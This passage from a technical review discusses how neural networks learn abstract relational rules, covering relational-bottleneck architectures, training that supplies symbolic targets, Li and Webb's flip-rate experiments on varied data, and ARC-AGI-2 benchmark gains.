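A milder position is that networks can learn abstract rules from data, but learn them much faster with the right design. *The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction* (Webb, Frankland and colleagues, 2023) recommends a relational bottleneck, which is any mechanism that lets only relations pass from perception to reasoning.

Suppose a network sees a dog, a cat and the same dog again. It compares every picture with every other and writes 1 for "same" and 0 for "different":

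[[1, 0, 1], [0, 1, 0], [1, 0, 1]].

A plane, a car and the same plane give exactly this grid. If the later layers receive only the grid, whatever they learn from dogs and cats applies to planes and cars without further training. Training also has fewer solutions to search through, because the layers can't learn rules about features such as fur.

The entries usually come from dot products between the vectors of two objects. A dot product is the same in either order, so it works for sameness but not for "heavier than". The remedy is to encode each object in two ways, as attention does with queries and keys:

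r(x, y) = q(x) · k(y).

Let w_x be the weight of object x, and let q(x) = (w_x, 1) and k(y) = (1, −w_y). Their dot product is r(x, y) = w_x − w_y, which is 2 when x weighs 5 and y weighs 3, and −2 when the objects swap places.

PrediNet is an early relative of this idea, from Shanahan, Nikiforou and colleagues (2019), in *An Explicitly Relational Neural Network Architecture*. Each of its 32 heads uses attention to pick two objects from an image, e_1 and e_2, and computes

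d = e_1 W − e_2 W.

The matrix W turns each object into 16 numbers, so d holds 16 differences, perhaps in size or colour. All the heads share W, so PrediNet applies the same comparisons to every pair. It passes on only the differences and the positions of the two objects. Some features of an object could still be passed on, because the difference between an object and a blank patch is nearly a description of the object. PrediNet was tested on puzzles on a three-by-three grid, such as deciding whether the object in the top row also appears in the bottom row. After training on shapes made of five squares, it was more than 90 per cent accurate on all five puzzles, both with six-square shapes and with striped squares, all in new colours. None of the four other networks tested did this, although one was a relation network and another used ordinary attention.

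In *Emergent Symbols through Binding in External Memory*, Webb, Sinha and Cohen (2020) separated perception from reasoning more strictly with their emergent symbol binding network. One part of the network turns each image into a vector. Another part, the controller, is a recurrent network that never receives these vectors. The two parts interact only through a memory with two columns. At each step, the network stores the image's vector in one column and a vector from the controller in the other. It also compares the new image with those already in memory, and gives the controller the vector it wrote beside the best match, along with a score for how good the match was.

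When the controller sees a dog, a cat and the same dog again, it gets a poor match at the second step and a good match with the first entry at the third. A plane, a car and the same plane produce nearly the same signals. The match score matters because softmax weights add up to one even when nothing matches. Without the score, the network did worse at judging whether two images were the same, but no worse on tasks that only required finding the best match.

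The experiment used 100 written characters and four tasks, including one on ABA patterns. After training on just five of the characters, the network was at least 95 per cent accurate on problems made from the other 95. On the same-or-different task, training on two characters was enough. Every comparison network failed under these conditions, including a transformer and two other networks with external memory, though some did well after training on more characters.

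Altabaa, Webb and colleagues (2023), in *Abstractors and Relational Cross-Attention*, built the bottleneck into a transformer. The Abstractor keeps the attention weights, α_ij, but replaces the values, which would normally describe the tokens:

a_i = Σ_j α_ij s_j.

Here s_j is a "symbol", a learned vector that identifies object j, for example by its place in the list, without describing it. The queries and keys still come from the objects, so a_i records how object i relates to the others.

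One of its tests used 64 random vectors ranked in a fixed order. The models were trained on half of the 4,096 possible pairs and tested on pairs they had not seen. The Abstractor learned the order, but a fully connected network and a bottleneck network with symmetric dot products did not. In another test, the Abstractor learned to sort lists of ten objects from far fewer examples than a transformer of similar size. Earlier training on a related ordering helped the Abstractor but not the transformer.

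These tests of combinatorial generalisation are less demanding than they look. Most of the tasks for the first two networks concerned sameness, which has no distinct roles. In the ordering test, almost every object appeared in both roles during training. For about half of the test pairs, training also included the same two objects the other way round, which determines the answer.

A network with a strict bottleneck also can't answer many ordinary questions. If the answer to "What does box B contain?" is "banana", the network can't produce that word from relations alone once it has discarded the objects. These networks avoided the problem because they only had to answer yes or no, choose from a list, or give a set of positions. For mathematics problems, Altabaa and colleagues gave the Abstractor an ordinary route for the contents as well. It was still more accurate than transformers, including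 one with about as many parameters, on all five types of problem.

Finding the objects is a further difficulty. *Systematic Visual Reasoning through Object-Centric Relational Abstraction* (Webb, Mondal and Cohen, 2023) points out that earlier bottleneck networks generally relied on images already divided into objects. Slight shifts in the objects' positions or added visual noise could also impair the emergent symbol binding network. The paper's model adds a component that learns to separate the objects.

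### Changing what the network has to learn

A designer can also change the training instead of the network. In 2018, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained recurrent networks to turn commands into actions. Vankov and Bowers (2019), in *Training Neural Networks to Encode Symbols Enables Combinatorial Generalization*, describe the kind of failure Lake and Baroni found, in which a network that had practised "walk left" and "run twice" could not carry out "run left".

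Vankov and Bowers trained a similar network, an LSTM, to read three role-filler pairs, such as dog as subject, eat as verb and steak as patient, and then name the filler of one role. Three roles and ten fillers give 6,000 possible trials, counting the order of the pairs. The researchers withheld the 600 in which one particular filler took one particular role. With only this task, the LSTM was right on 30 per cent of the withheld trials. When it also had to output a symbolic code for the whole sequence, its accuracy on the original question rose to 74 per cent, and the code was right 93 per cent of the time.

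The code has numbered slots for the symbols and a grid for each argument of the verb. If "eat" is in slot 1, "steak" in slot 2 and "dog" in slot 3, the first grid has a 1 in row 1, column 3, which means that "dog" is the first argument of "eat". An extra input assigned each symbol to a slot, and the assignment changed at random from trial to trial, so the network had to learn to put every filler in every slot. The code for "dog" is therefore the same whichever role the dog plays, and the grids record the role.

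Their second experiment isolates the effect of binding. A convolutional network saw three objects, one above another, and had to choose the odd one out. Green objects appeared in training, but never as the odd one. When the odd one was green, the network scored 29 per cent, slightly below the 33 per cent expected from guessing. It scored 99 per cent when it also had to output the symbolic code, which did not include colour. When the code listed the three positions but not which one was different, the network scored only 34 per cent.

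Ordinary networks can therefore answer correctly about withheld pairings. But the designers still supplied the structure through the target outputs instead of the architecture. Few learners receive a symbolic description with every example. The LSTM figures may also be a little high, because performance on the withheld trials determined when training stopped.

In a 2023 article in *Nature*, Lake and Baroni reported training a standard transformer by meta-learning, without symbolic targets. They used a long series of small tasks, each with its own made-up words and rules. "Dax" might mean a red circle in one task and something else in the next, so the network had to infer meanings from the examples in each task instead of memorising them. It then interpreted new instructions about as accurately as people did, but it still failed on new sentence structures and on outputs longer than those in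 training. Gupta and colleagues later extended the method to image networks, and the 2026 study of recombination found similar limits.

### Varied data and the flip rate

Li and Webb make a more direct case for training in their November 2026 paper, because they varied the data and the architecture separately and looked inside the networks. Their task is a shorter version of the one Yang and colleagues gave Llama, with only one complete ABA or ABB pattern before the unfinished one. The answer is "cherry" after "apple box apple, cherry jar" and "jar" after "apple box box, cherry jar".

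The third word determines the rule. Li and Webb averaged the network's vectors at that word over 1,000 ABA prompts, and again over 1,000 ABB prompts made of the same words. The averages, e_A and e_B, differ in the role of the third word, A or B, but not in the particular words. In a new ABA prompt, they then changed the third word's vector z to

z − e_A + e_B

at every layer. If the network uses a code for the role that does not depend on the word, it should now follow ABB and answer "jar" instead of "cherry". The flip rate is the percentage of prompts for which this happens.

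| What changed | Vocabulary | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples, from 200 to 100,000 | 10,000 | Near 0 to 100% |
| Size of the vocabulary | 50, 100, 500 | 0%, 5%, close to 100% |
| Number of rules, from 2 to 10 | 100 | 5% to 95% |
| Share of words tied to one role, from none to all | Not specified (100 to 20,000 across these experiments) | 98% to near 0 |
| Transformer replaced by a network without attention | 10,000 | 100% for both |

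A low flip rate can have different causes. The network trained on 200 examples failed completely on new prompts, whereas the one trained with a vocabulary of 100 answered them correctly, so it must have solved the task in some other way. Li and Webb measured these rates when accuracy first reached 95 per cent, and much longer training eventually produced a sharp rise in the flip rate even with 50 or 100 words. The ten rules were also patterns of five words, such as ABCCC, while the two were patterns of three, so the effect of using ten rules cannot be attributed to their number alone.

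The size of the network also affected the flip rate. With 50 words, the rate was 96 per cent for a two-layer transformer with about half a million parameters when it reached the accuracy threshold, and 0 for the standard network, with 12 layers and about 86 million parameters. The larger network reached the threshold much sooner, and Li and Webb suggest that only it could hold a solution based on the statistics of particular words.

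They then removed features of the transformer one at a time. The flip rate stayed at 100 per cent when queries, keys and values shared one matrix, and when each position had its own weights in the fully connected layers. It averaged about 90 per cent when a small network replaced the dot products. Finally, they removed attention completely. A fully connected network that received all the words at once had a flip rate of 100 per cent in all five runs. It needed about 40,000 training steps to reach its highest accuracy, compared with about 20,000 for the transformer.

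This network still had some built-in help. It used the same learned vector for a word in every position, which is the common format that van Steenkiste and colleagues assumed in their argument. Every prompt also had the same five-word layout, so a fixed set of weights could compare the third word with the first two. The experiment provides no evidence that such a network could find box B in a list of arbitrary length.

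Tying every word to a fixed role turns the task into the reversal test from the restaurant stories. Half of the vocabulary appears only as A during training and the other half only as B, and the test prompts swap the two groups. A network can solve the training prompts by checking which earlier word the third one matches, or by learning which words are A-words. Only the first method works after the swap. With 100 words, the networks failed the reversed prompts. With a large vocabulary, they passed at every level of bias, and the network without attention made no errors with 10,000 words. The networks may have learned the comparison because it is easier than memorising the roles of 10,000 words.

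These successes are hard to reconcile with the flip rate, which fell to almost 0 when every word had a fixed role. The flip-rate curve starts at 98 per cent, far above the 5 per cent for a vocabulary of 100, so it may come from networks with a larger vocabulary, which handled the reversed prompts without difficulty. If so, some networks passed the strictest behavioural test without the signature that Li and Webb treat as evidence of symbols. The measurement may partly explain the low flip rate. When every word has a fixed role, the third word comes from one group in the ABA prompts and from the other in the ABB prompts, so the difference between the averages reflects the words as well as the role.

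A second task required binding, as in "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the answer is "tall". When any word could be a name or a description, swapping the codes for the first and second pair flipped the answer every time. When every word had a fixed role, the swap flipped it 44 per cent of the time. With only five words in the vocabulary the rate was 23 per cent, and the network without attention again reached 100 per cent.

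Li and Webb conclude that symbolic mechanisms arise mainly from diverse data rather than architecture. Their results support this well for the tasks they used, but those tasks are tiny, and the transformers developed only the first part of the circuit that Yang and colleagues found in Llama. In the more complicated café stories, varied fillers were enough only for the networks with a separate memory, so architecture may matter more as the task gets harder.

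### A benchmark that rose from 3 to 96 per cent

Large models have become much better at inferring unfamiliar rules. In each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. In May 2025, Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* that OpenAI's o3 scored 3 per cent. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 per cent, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted.

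The rise shows that such systems can work out new rules from a few examples, but not how they do it. A model could get the same score by binding objects to roles with separate codes, by writing out many candidate rules and checking each against the examples, or by drawing on practice with similar puzzles. The puzzles also don't withhold particular pairings of filler and role from a model's training, so a correct answer is not specific evidence for any of the three properties. Evidence about the mechanism has to come from interventions on a model's activations, and researchers have mostly done these on smaller, older models.

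### The cost in examples

The remaining argument for building the properties in is the amount of data that networks need without them. Hummel and Heaton note that children learn to converse within about three years and can learn a word from two or three examples, while a language model's training text would take a person thousands of years to read. In their simulations, LISA drew each inference from a single example. But it started with hand-written features for everything in the example, and a child has to learn or inherit such features.

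The bottleneck networks are fairer evidence, because they learned their codes from images. In the hardest conditions, the emergent symbol binding network learned from at most a few hundred problems, and it learned "same or different" from four. Li and Webb's transformer needed about 100,000 examples to reach a flip rate of 100 per cent, and most of their other experiments used millions. The emergent symbol binding network needed less data partly because its designers supplied some of the knowledge. A network that can pass on only relations does not have to learn from data that the objects themselves are irrelevant, but the same restriction would do harm on a task where they are relevant.

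Comparisons with people also depend on whether earlier experience is counted. The infants who learned ABA patterns from a short recording had already been hearing speech for seven months. A trained language model also has earlier experience with language, and Llama3-70B could usually continue such patterns after two examples in its prompt. If only those examples are counted, it learns new rules quickly, but its training involved vastly more words than any child hears.

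Children first learn to hand over one object on request, then two, and so on. At about the time they can count five, they quickly extend the skill to larger numbers. The review by Webb and colleagues describes a study in which the emergent symbol binding network showed the same jump. A transformer took about as long to learn each new number as the last, and an LSTM took longer each time. But a strict bottleneck doesn't fit human reasoning in general, because the content of a problem affects how well people reason about it. Webb and colleagues therefore suggest a graded bottleneck that lets some information about the objects through.
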